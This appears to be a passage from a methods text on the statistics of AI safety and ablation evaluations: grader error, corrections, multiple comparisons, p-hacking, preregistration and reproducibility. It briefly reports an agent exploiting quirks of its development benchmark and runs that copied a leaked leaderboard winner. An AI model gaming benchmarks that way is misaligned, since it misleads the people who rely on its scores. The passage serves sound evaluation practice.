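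Unreadable answers explain part of the remaining drop. On the multiple-choice tests, the rule for extracting answers failed on 0.3 percent of Opus's direct answers and 5.7 percent of its map-reduce answers. Gringras counted these failures as unsafe, so Opus's safety score fell by 14.7 points under map-reduce. Excluding the failures reduces the drop to 10.7 points. A company that relies on such a rule should report its failure rate in each arm, because a component can change an answer's layout without changing how safe it is.

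In a separate experiment, Gringras gave five models the same 220 questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The share of non-sycophantic answers was 33.7 percent in multiple-choice form and 53.3 percent in open-ended form. GPT-5.2 ranked first in the multiple-choice version and Opus in the open-ended one. On MMLU, accuracy fell from 85.4 percent in multiple-choice form to 76.2 percent in open-ended form. These differences combine the effects of answer format and grading method, since a fixed rule scored the multiple-choice answers and a model graded the open-ended ones.

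The open-ended format also raised BBQ and TruthfulQA scores by about 5 points, whereas losing the answer options in map-reduce lowered them. The drop in map-reduce therefore probably came from converting open-ended answers back to the options at the end, rather than from the open-ended questions.

### Averages and graders that hide what a component does

The average effect of map-reduce on sycophancy was a rise of 0.4 points, which was not significant. It combines very different results (percentage of answers that resisted sycophancy):

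| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 32.2 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 30.4 | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 33.4 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 | 29.8 | +18.8 |

A developer who read only the average would expect no change from switching to map-reduce, whichever model the product used. The critic's average effect was also small, but accuracy with the critic fell from 84.9 to 67.9 percent on BBQ questions whose answer is in the passage. It rose slightly on questions for which the right answer is that the passage does not contain the answer.

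Gringras stresses that the choice of benchmark explained 15.1 percent of the variation in outcomes and the scaffold only 0.5 percent. This is only weak evidence that scaffolds are unimportant, because benchmarks differ in difficulty by design and opposite scaffold effects on different models cancel out in the scaffold's share.

The choice of grader changed several conclusions. An earlier version of the study used keyword rules to detect refusals. For the October 2026 version, Gringras graded the refusal test with Gemini 3 Flash, as preregistered, and compared the two methods on five exploratory findings. Only one finding was about the same under both. An apparent fall of 14.2 points for DeepSeek became a rise of 3.6, and the measured rate at which sub-questions leaked information fell from 39.3 to 4.4 percent. According to Gringras, the keyword rules would treat the lengthy reasoning that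 scaffolds produce as partial compliance with a request, so some of the apparent loss of safety was a change in the style of the answers.

The evidence for the model grader is stronger but not conclusive. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with it on 94.7 percent of 3,451 checked verdicts. GPT-5.2 agreed less often in a smaller check. On a sample of 50 refusal-test answers, Cohen's kappa was 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. People did not regrade the answers, and model graders can share the same mistakes.

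Simple programming errors can do just as much harm. In tests of commercial agent frameworks, Gringras found that a faulty extraction rule had created a false gap of 48 points. Reading the raw answers next to their scores revealed the error.

The study has other limits, most of which Gringras acknowledges. Each scaffold came with its own internal prompts, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the arrangement of calls from the effect of the wording. The scaffolds were simple and lacked the retrieval and specialised tools of a commercial product. A configuration error limited them to half the planned output length. Three of the four main tests are multiple-choice, so the 7.3-point fall might be much smaller in a product whose users never see answer options.

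Gringras also built the testing code mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested. Many small decisions about prompts and extraction rules could have favored that model. With Opus's scores excluded, the drop under map-reduce is still 5.6 points and highly significant, but the small effects of ReAct and the critic are no longer significant. Excluding the scores does not undo any choices Opus influenced, so Gringras calls for an independent replication with code built using another model.

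### Why more items do not fix the choice of grader

Miller's division of variance into data noise and prediction noise treats the prompt and the grader as fixed. Messing adds them as sources of variation. In a simplified form that leaves out temperature and some of the interactions, the score for item $i$ with prompt wording $v$ and grader $m$ is

$$Y_{ivm} = \mu + a_i + p_v + g_m + (ag)_{im} + (pg)_{vm} + e_{ivm}$$

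Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ is the effect of the item, $p_v$ that of the wording and $g_m$ that of the grader. The term $(ag)_{im}$ is an interaction. It covers cases in which a grader is unusually strict about one particular answer. The term $(pg)_{vm}$ does the same for a grader and a wording, and $e_{ivm}$ is the remaining noise. For an average over $N$ items, $V$ wordings and $M$ graders, the variance is approximately

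$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y) = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_p^2}{V} + \frac{\sigma_g^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_{ag}^2}{NM} + \frac{\sigma_{pg}^2}{VM} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{NVM}$$

Three of these terms, $\sigma_p^2$, $\sigma_g^2$ and $\sigma_{pg}^2$, do not contain $N$, so adding items does not reduce them in a study with one wording and one grader. Suppose equally reasonable graders would give the company's unfiltered pipeline unsafe-answer rates that differ by a standard deviation of 2 points. With 200 requests, the usual standard error is 1.8 points and the full one is 2.7. With 20,000 requests, the usual standard error falls to 0.18 points, but the full one is still 2.0.

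The usual interval therefore becomes less trustworthy as a test grows. Messing showed this with matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of model answers. The aim was to estimate the average verdict across three model graders and five wordings. The usual 95 percent interval, based on one grader and one wording, contained that average reasonably often with 100 matches but only 78 percent of the time with 2,000.

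The safety data came from AILuminate, a benchmark that checks answers for 12 kinds of hazard. Three model graders scored 141 answers that four models had given to 36 prompts. About 94 percent of the verdicts were "safe", and the graders differed mainly on the borderline cases. The variance of the average safety score divided as follows:

| Source | Share of variance (percent) |
|---|---|
| Choice of grader | 43.8 |
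| Differences between items within a hazard category | 20.8 |
| Interaction of item and grader | 16.7 |
| Interaction of wording and grader | 12.4 |
| Wording alone | Under 0.5 |

The last figure covers only the wording of the grader's instructions, because the models had already written their answers. Rewording those instructions had almost no effect on average across the three graders, but the 12.4 percent interaction shows that it changed individual graders' verdicts in different directions. Anyone who relies on one grader could therefore get different results with different wording. The figure does not measure how the wording of the requests or of the pipeline's own instructions affects safety.

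With only three graders, the 43.8 percent is itself a rough estimate. The result does not depend on a single unusual grader, though. The three grader-related terms account for 73 percent of the variance together, and for 68 to 83 percent when Messing leaves out any one of the three. On MMLU, which has an answer key and needs no grader, items accounted for about 80 percent. A pilot on the company's own pipeline would be more informative than either set of percentages. (MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, paid Messing's salary for the work.)

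Adding graders is fairly cheap. For the AILuminate answers, Messing estimates that three graders with three wordings each would cut the standard error by 49 percent compared with one grader and one wording, at nine times the cost. Five wordings with eight repeats each would cut the standard error by only another 5 percent, at 120 times the cost.

An ablation avoids part of this problem. If the same grader scores both arms and is equally strict with both, its strictness cancels out of the difference, so the 43.8 percent does not apply to the company's 4 points. But if the grader is stricter with one arm, that gap in strictness remains in the measured difference. Messing lists interactions between the tested system and the grader among the things the model leaves out, and this is the term that matters most for an ablation.

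### Correcting a score for grader error

A grader can make two kinds of error. Its sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe answers that it marks as unsafe, and its specificity is the share of truly safe answers that it marks as safe. If the true unsafe-answer rate is $\theta$, the expected observed rate is

$$p = \theta \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity})$$

The first part is unsafe answers that the grader catches, and the second is false alarms. Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

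$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

If the company's grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, the observed 7 percent becomes (0.07 − 0.02)/0.88, or about 5.7 percent, and the observed 3 percent becomes about 1.1 percent. The estimated reduction from the filter rises from 4 points to 4.5, and the relative reduction rises from 57 percent to 80 percent. With a true rate of 1.1 percent, about four of the six answers marked unsafe in the filtered arm would be false alarms. When failures are rare, false alarms make up a large share of the apparent failures even if the grader is very specific.

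The company has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from answers that people have also graded, which adds uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. In simulations with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, this interval contained the true rate about 95 percent of the time. The interval that ignored grader error almost never contained it, except at a few values of the true rate.

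With 100 human-graded answers of each kind, the company's corrected rate in the filtered arm would have a standard error of about 2.1 points, compared with 1.2 before the correction. Most of the increase comes from uncertainty about specificity, because almost all the answers are safe. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the human grading unequally. For a grader like the company's and an observed rate of 7 percent, their approximate rule gives about six safe answers for each unsafe one.

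If both arms share the same error rates, the difference between them is easier to correct than either rate, because the false alarms cancel out:

$$\theta_{\text{without}} - \theta_{\text{with}} = \frac{p_{\text{without}} - p_{\text{with}}}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

If a grader is better than chance and its error rates are the same with and without the component being tested, grader error can shrink a real effect but cannot create one. A safety component can easily make those error rates differ.

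Suppose the filter prevents no unsafe answers, and the true unsafe-answer rate is 2 percent in both arms. Without the filter, the model refuses many harmful requests at length, explaining the topic as it declines. The grader mistakes some of these refusals for compliance, so its specificity is 0.947. With the filter, many of the same requests get a short standard message that the grader always classifies correctly, and its specificity rises to 0.988. Sensitivity is 0.90 in both arms. The observed rates are then 7 percent without the filter and 3 percent with it, as in the company's test, and the entire difference comes from grading errors.

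Applying one correction to both arms makes this worse. With the earlier figures of 0.90 and 0.98, it would again give 5.7 and 1.1 percent, enlarging a nonexistent effect from 4 to 4.5 points. To detect the problem, the company needs human grades from both arms to estimate their error rates separately, because a grader validated only on the unfiltered pipeline may perform quite differently on the filtered one.

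### Using a few human grades

Researchers often check a model grader against a small human-graded sample, report high agreement and then run their tests on the model's scores alone. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated this practice and found that high agreement protects poorly against false positives. For yes-or-no verdicts, graders with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, which researchers commonly call almost perfect, could produce false positives about 37 percent of the time. For scores on a five-point scale, the false-positive rate was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on most measures. This is probably because a very consistent grader adds little random noise, so even a small bias towards one arm becomes statistically significant.

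A constructed example in the paper shows that bias can also hide a real improvement. A developer adds style rules that make a program's feedback shorter and better, with a true gain of 1.5 points out of 25. The model grader is biased toward long answers. Over 60 items, it rates the new version 0.08 points lower, with a 95 percent interval from −1.15 to 0.98, so the rules appear to have no effect. The grader's agreement with human grades is high, at 0.83. After correction with 15 human-graded items per version, the estimated gain is 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

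The correction Arawjo uses is called prediction-powered inference. In its basic form, it takes the grader's average score over all the answers in an arm and adds the average difference between the human and model scores on the human-graded ones:

$$\hat\theta = \bar g_{\text{all}} + \overline{(h - g)}_{\text{human-graded}}$$

Here $g$ is the grader's score and $h$ is the human's. A later refinement gives the grader's scores less weight when they match the human scores poorly. The company doesn't need to know why the grader favours one arm, since the human grades measure the bias directly. But it must choose the answers for human grading at random, and in a paired comparison it should grade both arms' answers to the same requests. It must also not use those answers to improve the grader's instructions, because the sample would then underestimate the grader's error.

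Lee and colleagues show that the prediction-powered estimate can be biased if the human-graded answers have a different true rate from the test answers, even when the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The arms of a successful ablation have different true rates by definition, so human grades from one arm cannot be reused for the other. The Rogan-Gladen correction allows reuse, but only if the grader's error rates are the same in both arms. Human grading of a separate random sample from each arm avoids both problems.

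How much the model grader helps depends on $\rho$, its correlation with human grades. With $N$ answers per arm, of which people grade $n$, the combined data are worth about as much as this number of human grades:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2\left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)}$$

If $\rho^2$ is 0.4, human grades for 50 of 1,000 answers are worth about 81 human grades, and human grades for 50 of 200 answers are worth about 71. Arawjo considers 0.4 the minimum for a worthwhile grader and would not use one below 0.2.

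Arawjo recommends at least 30 human grades per arm and sets an absolute minimum of 15. These numbers are too low for a safety test with rare failures. A random sample of 30 answers from the company's filtered arm would contain about one unsafe answer, or none. Even if the grader made no mistakes on 30 safe answers, its false-alarm rate could still be almost 10 percent, higher than the unsafe-answer rate in either arm.

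People should therefore grade the answers where their grades could change the result. The company's grader marked 20 answers as unsafe across both arms, and a person who doesn't know which arm each came from can read all 20 in one sitting to find the false alarms. Finding unsafe answers that the grader missed takes more reading, because a small sample of the other 380 could easily contain none. With only 200 harmful requests, people could reasonably grade all 400 answers and leave the model grader for tests too large to read.

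Even with reliable grades, the company needs an interval suited to a small test. In simulations with fewer than 100 items, Arawjo found that bootstrap intervals for paired yes-or-no results were too narrow. The Bonett-Price interval did better, and its worst results were also more accurate than those of Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian paired method. The Bonett-Price method adds one to each of the two counts of changed requests and two to the total, then applies the usual paired formula. If human grading confirmed the company's 10 and 2 changes, the interval for the filter's effect would be 0.4 to 7.5 points.

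## Multiple comparisons and choices made after seeing the data

The filter's p-value of 0.039 and its interval of 0.4 to 7.5 points assume that the company planned this one comparison and would have reported it whatever the result. Ablation studies rarely work that way. Suppose the company also ablates the critic and a second filter that checks answers, and runs all three ablations on four test sets. That makes 12 tests. If none of the components has any effect and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 0.05 threshold is

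$$1 - 0.95^{12} = 0.46$$

The tests are not quite independent, because the three ablations on each test set share the same full-pipeline results. This usually lowers the chance of at least one false positive somewhat, but the expected number of false positives is still 12 × 0.05 = 0.6.

### Three corrections

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests, which is 46 percent here. The false discovery rate is the average share of false positives among the results that a study declares significant:

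$$\mathrm{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{false discoveries}}{\text{all discoveries}}\right]$$

The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the results a study declares significant. The share counts as zero if the study declares nothing significant. Controlling this rate is less strict than controlling the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of at least one false positive. According to *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026), controlling the false discovery rate is common in exploratory work with many tests.

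The Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with $0.05/m$, where $m$ is the number of tests. This keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5 percent, however the tests are related.

Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee as the Bonferroni correction and never yields fewer significant results. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on. The analyst stops at the first p-value above its threshold and counts that result and all later ones as not significant.

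The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate if the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways. The analyst compares the $i$-th smallest p-value with $0.05 \times i/m$, finds the largest $i$ that passes, and declares that result and all those with smaller p-values significant, even if some of them missed their own thresholds. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) gives the equivalent adjusted p-value, which the analyst compares directly with 0.05:

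$$q_{(i)} = \min_{j \ge i} \frac{p_{(j)}\, m}{j}$$

If the company tests three components on one test set, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0167, so the filter's p-value of 0.039 is not significant. Under Holm's procedure, it would be significant only if the other two components had p-values small enough to pass first. With 12 changed requests, the filter would have needed a split of 11 to 1 (p = 0.006) instead of 10 to 2 to pass regardless of the other components' results.

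### Liu's ten comparisons

In the ten-seed experiment, Liu compared tool use alone with ten larger combinations of components. All ten scored lower. The thresholds for the ten p-values are:

| Components added to tool use | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, reasoning | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| Planning, reasoning, reflection | 0.001 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
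| Reflection | 0.008 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| Memory, reflection | 0.011 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| Planning, memory, reasoning | 0.016 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| All four | 0.023 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| Reasoning | 0.364 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| Planning | 0.365 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| Reasoning, reflection | 0.450 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| Memory | 0.679 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Holm's procedure stops at the third row, so two comparisons survive. Benjamini-Hochberg keeps six.

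Liu instead reports that five of six comparisons are significant and that four survive Holm's correction, but does not list the six. Even before correction, the smaller family makes the harm look more consistent, since five of six is a larger share than six of ten. The count of four also doesn't match the published p-values, because in any six of those comparisons with exactly five significant results, all five would survive the correction.

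Liu's main comparison, between tool use alone and the full system (p = 0.023), remains significant after correction in any such family of six comparisons but not in the family of ten. The retest on the nine later seeds gave p = 0.046. That would be fair evidence if Liu had settled on this one comparison after the first seed, but the same seeds were also used for the other nine comparisons.

No mathematical rule determines which tests belong in a family. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) sensibly groups tests "by their claims, not by convenience". If the company would announce success when any of its 12 tests came out significant, all 12 belong together. If it would announce success only when the filter worked on all four test sets, it can test each at 0.05 without correction, because one lucky result would not be enough. Kotawala shows how much the family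 depends on the claim when ranking models on a leaderboard. With ten models, claims about neighbours in the ranking require a family of 9 tests, while claims about every pair require 45. Kotawala fixes both families before looking at any p-values.

### What correction costs

A stricter threshold lowers power. With 200 requests and the effect the company observed, the large-sample version of McNemar's test has about 65 percent power for a single comparison and 48 percent after a Bonferroni correction for three. Arawjo simulated small evaluations with 3 to 20 arms and found that Holm's procedure had only 22 percent power to detect the best arm from yes-or-no scores. The procedure's family-wise error rate was about 2 percent, so it was stricter than necessary.

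More data can make up for this, and the number of extra requests grows slowly as tests are added. To keep 80 percent power, the company would need about 380 requests for three tests and about 500 for twelve, compared with 290 for one. Kotawala calculates that correcting for 40 comparisons multiplies the required sample by 2.11.

Switching to false discovery rate control recovers some power but produces more false positives. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), which looks for combinations of personal attributes that a model treats unfairly, tested corrections on data with planted effects. Holm flagged almost the same combinations as Bonferroni. Benjamini-Hochberg, which controls the false discovery rate, found more of the planted effects, but a much smaller share of the combinations it flagged were real. The extra false positives are tolerable for a developer looking for components worth a second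 experiment, but not for a company about to announce that its filter works.

Correcting for multiple comparisons sometimes removes few significant results. In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, 7 of 16 tests were significant before Holm's correction and 6 after it. The test that lost significance was a negative control, a case chosen because no effect should appear there.

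The company can also avoid the stricter threshold by naming one primary comparison in advance. If it writes down before the experiment that the filter's effect on these 200 harmful requests will decide the matter, it can test that effect at 0.05, because only one test could then produce the main result by chance. The same p-value of 0.039 would be significant. The other eleven tests become secondary, and the company either corrects them as a group or reports them as exploratory.

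### Counting the test sets on which a component works

Researchers often summarise a table of results by counting the datasets with a significant improvement. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, showed why this count is usually too high. With 100 independent datasets and no real difference on any of them, the chance of at least one significant result is 99.4 percent. (Their simulation gives 96.3 percent, which is the theoretical chance of two or more.)

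They replace the count with an estimate that exceeds the true number at most 5 percent of the time. To claim an improvement on at least $u$ of $N$ datasets, the analyst takes the $u$-th smallest p-value and calculates

$$p^{u/N} = (N - u + 1)\, p_{(u)}$$

The estimate is the largest $u$ for which this value and the values for all smaller $u$ are at most 0.05. In one of their examples, a new method for classifying the sentiment of product reviews beat an older one significantly in 10 of 12 setups. The sixth-smallest p-value was 0.0038, and 7 × 0.0038 is 0.027, which passes. The seventh was 0.0119, and 6 × 0.0119 is 0.071, which fails. The data therefore support an improvement in at least 6 setups.

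When the datasets are independent, a second formula combines the larger p-values and can give a higher count than the naive one. For two word-tagging models in 23 languages, the naive count is 11 and the combined estimate is 16. In 7 of the 11 languages with a significant difference, the model that Dror and colleagues treat as the challenger had the lower accuracy, so the 16 can only be a count of languages in which the models differ in either direction. The second formula is also unreliable for related datasets. In a simulation with correlated results and no true effects, it overestimated the count 23 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for the first formula. Test sets of harmful requests often include requests taken from one another, so the first formula is the better choice for safety components.

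### Reporting the best of many versions

Trying many versions and keeping the best creates the same problem, even if nobody calculates a p-value. Suppose the company writes twelve versions of the filter's instructions, each with a true unsafe-answer rate of 3 percent, and their test results vary independently. Each version averages 6 unsafe answers in 200, but the best of the twelve averages 2.4. The company would report a rate of about 1.2 percent, but the rate on new requests would be about 3 percent.

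Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, measured how large this effect can be in an agent that uses the model GLM-4.7 to write programs that find recurring patterns in DNA. The agent works in rounds, and each run keeps its best program so far. In the full version, the agent is instructed to imitate the scientific method by stating a hypothesis, predicting the score, writing the code and explaining the result. Smith also collected 114 independent single attempts with the same instructions. They averaged 0.764 on the development benchmark, but the expected best score from 15 such attempts is 0.846. An agent whose score rose from 0.76 to 0.85 over 15 rounds might therefore have learned nothing from one round to the next. To account for this, Smith compared each version of the agent with the best of 15 single attempts, so that both had the same number of chances to score well by luck.

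The usual remedy is to choose a version using one set of requests and measure it on another set not used in the choice. This check removed the apparent advantage of Cognetti and Krishnamachari's answer review. In one of Smith's runs, the score on a held-out benchmark of real DNA data rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699, while the agent kept improving on the development benchmark. By the end, the agent was exploiting features of the development benchmark that were absent from real data.

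A held-out set no longer provides an independent test once someone uses it to pick a winner. Smith scored hundreds of programs on the real data, and the highest score, 0.882, came from a setup whose two other runs reached only 0.805 and 0.702. The company would need a third set of requests to find out whether a winner picked this way was really better.

### Choices that nobody records

Researchers can also search for a result without meaning to. Suppose an engineer reading the company's results notices that one of the two requests that turned unsafe was badly worded. Dropping it changes the split from 10 to 2 into 10 to 1, and the p-value falls from 0.039 to 0.012, which is below even the corrected threshold for three components. The engineer may be right about the wording, but would probably not have examined the ten favourable requests as closely. Removing one of those ten instead would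 have given a p-value of 0.065.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, lists many such choices, including the model version, the prompt, the temperature, how often to retry a failed call, how to extract answers and which responses to exclude. Each new attempt takes seconds and costs pennies, and abandoned attempts don't appear in the published paper. Vaccaro tested whether models show anchoring, a pull towards a number mentioned earlier, in 2,430 versions of one experiment. The results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Some of the variation is legitimate, since the versions differed in model family and question content as well as in arbitrary details, and anchoring may be stronger in some models. But a researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a robustness check.

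The largest measurement of this problem concerns models that label text, as a grader does in an ablation. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and five to seven prompts per task. It then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, such as the manifestos of two parties, once with human labels and once with each model's labels. The conclusions disagreed about 31 percent of the time for the best models and 50 percent for the smallest. Random conclusions would have been wrong about 62 percent of the time.

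They also asked whether, for each hypothesis, at least one combination of model and prompt would produce a chosen wrong answer. Choosing the combination this way could create a significant effect for 94.4 percent of the hypotheses with no significant difference in the human labels, hide 98.1 percent of the significant differences, and reverse the direction of 68.3 percent. Chance could produce a first figure this high, because 90 independent tests of a true null would yield at least one false positive 99 percent of the time. The reversals are more worrying, since chance alone rarely produces a significant result in the wrong direction when the true difference is large.

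The 31 percent partly reflects the sharp threshold. A human p-value of 0.049 and a model p-value of 0.051 count as a disagreement, and error rates approached 70 percent near 0.05, but they remained substantial far from it. The models tested, with GPT-4o among the best, are also well behind current ones. Baumann and colleagues found that larger models made fewer such errors, though the gains shrank with size, and that the prompt's style and level of detail explained less than 1 percent of the variance their analysis could account for. They recommend fixing the configurations in advance and reporting all of them. Messing estimates that averaging scores over well-chosen graders and wordings narrows the range open to manipulation by about 43 percent.

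### Committing in advance

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting the data. The company would specify the requests, the exact prompts and model versions, the grader, the exclusion rules, the number of runs and the primary comparison. Vaccaro's template also includes a question about how many prompts and models the researchers tried beforehand, because a registered prompt may have been chosen for scoring best on similar data. Researchers can still run exploratory analyses, but they have to label them as exploratory in the report.

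The main objection, made by the economist John Horton and colleagues in 2023, is that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because anyone can rerun it. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes a hidden search easier, and that rerunning the published version repeats only the choices that worked. This reply is convincing about the need for a record but not about enforcement, since a dishonest researcher can run the whole study before registering it.

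In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose closing that gap by registering a study together with rules for which future models qualify, then running it on the first qualifying model released afterwards. To test this, they used 11 configurations on two tasks with no true effect. Models looked for AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020 in the first task, and judged which of two days of eating had fewer calories in the second. When a configuration produced a false effect on one model, the effect failed to appear on the next model in 73.9 percent of cases on the first task and 72.7 percent on the second. In their preregistered test on a new model, Grok 4.20, six of seven false effects disappeared.

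The food result is weaker than it sounds. A configuration counted as producing a false effect if it chose the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs, and random guessing would meet that threshold 31 percent of the time. A chance effect would therefore fail to recur about 69 percent of the time, close to the figure Thomas and colleagues report. The protocol is also awkward for a company that needs to know whether its filter works with the model it already uses. The company could instead have someone write new harmful requests after registration, which would serve the same purpose without changing the model.

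Where researchers keep the registration matters too. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) froze its plan in a private repository and published a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Readers can use the hash to check that the plan has not changed since. But as the paper acknowledges, no independent party recorded the time, so the hash cannot prove that the plan came before the results. A public registry provides an independent record of the time for free.

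If several analyses are equally reasonable, the company can run them all and plot the effects from smallest to largest, which gives a specification curve. For example, four wordings, two graders and three exclusion rules make 24 analyses. If the filter's effect is between 3 and 5 points in all of them, the choice of analysis hardly matters. The 24 results are not independent confirmations, because they come from the same requests. Adding unreasonable analyses can also make any effect seem to depend on the choice of analysis. Vaccaro therefore recommends registering the list of analyses and the rule for combining them.

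### Looking at the results early

A plan must also specify when the experiment will stop. Suppose the company tests its filter after every 40 requests and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. With five looks at the data, a useless filter would pass this test about 14 percent of the time. Sequential monitoring allows early looks by using stricter thresholds for them. With the O'Brien-Fleming method and five equally spaced looks, the p-value must be below roughly 0.000005, 0.001, 0.008, 0.023 and 0.041 in turn. The last threshold is close to 0.05, so a company that never stops early loses little power. A futility rule instead ends an experiment early when it has little chance of succeeding.

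Gringras preregistered a comparison of scaffolds. Smith preregistered an ablation of individual components on 22 August 2026, before any runs, and added sequential monitoring. The plan fixed the primary outcome (the best score in the first 15 rounds), O'Brien-Fleming thresholds, futility rules and a maximum of ten runs per arm. Each main arm removed one part of the scientific-method instructions, such as the predictions or the explanations of failed predictions, and one arm removed all of the instructions.

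Smith expected that removing parts of the pipeline would lower the score, and registered one-sided tests that could detect only a fall. But the full version had the lowest average score of any arm, 0.794, compared with 0.846 for the arm without the instructions. The registered tests stopped for futility. Smith reports the reversal as a finding made after seeing the data, which is correct because a one-sided test gives no error rate for the other direction. Readers can tell that Smith expected the opposite only because the tests were registered.

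The best arm, with an average of 0.890, used a minimal prompt that Smith added in a later amendment, and it decisively beat the best of 15 single attempts. Smith compared ten arms with two pools of single attempts, making 20 comparisons, and labelled each result using an uncorrected threshold of 0.05. At the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025, the minimal prompt still passes against both pools, and the arm without explanations of failed predictions passes against one. A third arm, with p = 0.020 against one pool, no longer passes. The study provides weaker evidence about individual parts of the instructions, because ten runs per arm could reliably detect only differences of 0.063 or more, and many of the gaps between arms were 0.01 to 0.04.

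A data leak let two of the single attempts read the study's leaderboard and submit copies of an earlier winning program. Smith deleted all 36 runs from the period of the leak and kept the 88 before it. Choosing runs by date instead of by score is a good rule because it prevents researchers from keeping only convenient results. The deletion probably did not help Smith's conclusion either, since the copied program would have raised the standard that the arms failed to reach. Still, readers could have checked this if Smith had kept the files and published the analysis with and without the deleted runs. Twelve dated amendments to the plan record the deletion and other changes, including one arm that Smith launched before registering it.

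The registered outcome, measured on the development benchmark, was a poor guide to real performance. On the held-out DNA data, the best program from the minimal prompt scored 0.874, the best from the full version 0.877 and the best single attempt 0.876. Preregistration stopped Smith from switching to a more flattering measure, but it did not ensure that the development benchmark predicted real performance.

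## What reproducibility studies of language research have found

Preregistration makes it harder to search for a favourable result, but it cannot show that another team would get the same one. For that, somebody has to repeat the study, and researchers use the word "repeat" for several different exercises. The company could repeat the following parts of its filter experiment:

| What the company repeats | What it should get | What a different outcome suggests |
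|---|---|---|
| The computation: the same analysis of the same stored answers | Exactly 14 and 6 | A bug, or a step missing from the description |
| The result: new runs of both arms on the same requests | A difference near 4 points, within the range of prediction noise | A change in the model, the grader or the set-up |
| The finding: new requests, or another answering model | A fall in unsafe answers, perhaps of a different size | A lucky first result, or an effect limited to the original requests or model |

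Researchers do not agree on what "reproducibility" and "replicability" mean. Belz, Shimorina and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing*, compare definitions from six contexts and conclude that they are incompatible. The Association for Computing Machinery once swapped its definitions of the two terms.

A repetition can also succeed in one respect and fail in another. *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022) describes Cohen and colleagues' distinction between reproducing a value, a finding and a conclusion. In the company's case, the value is 4 points, the finding is that fewer answers were unsafe with the filter, and the conclusion is that the filter works.

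One study in the 2021 review shows that scores can be reproduced even when the conclusion drawn from them is doubtful. Rodrigues and colleagues (2020) rebuilt six systems from a 2018 competition on understanding arguments. One system matched its original score exactly, the other five came within 0.036 of theirs, and the ranking was identical. But the competition's test data contained unintended clues to the right answers. All the systems did much worse on a corrected version, which casts doubt on the conclusion that they could follow an argument.

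### What papers leave out

Most surveys of published papers measure what the papers report. They can show that a paper gives too little evidence to judge a claim, but the claim may still be true.

Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, examined the evaluations in 769 papers from 2010 to 2020. BLEU, the field's usual score, measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. A growing number of papers claimed an improvement based on a difference in BLEU alone, without a significance test or a human evaluation. Recent papers also tended to copy a competitor's score from an earlier publication without confirming that both systems had used the same data, so the scores may not be comparable.

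Benchmarks for language models have a similar problem. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only about 16 percent used statistical tests to compare models. Some of the untested differences would be statistically significant, since a gap of 20 points on thousands of items is too large to be due to chance in the choice of items, but readers have to work out which ones.

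Conferences have tried to improve reporting with checklists that authors complete when they submit a paper. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed 10,405 checklists from four conferences in 2020 and 2021, and compared them with 50 papers from 2018 that other researchers had checked by hand. Reporting was more common on eight of ten items after the checklist was introduced, including summary statistics such as means and error bars. The answers then hardly changed from one conference to the next.

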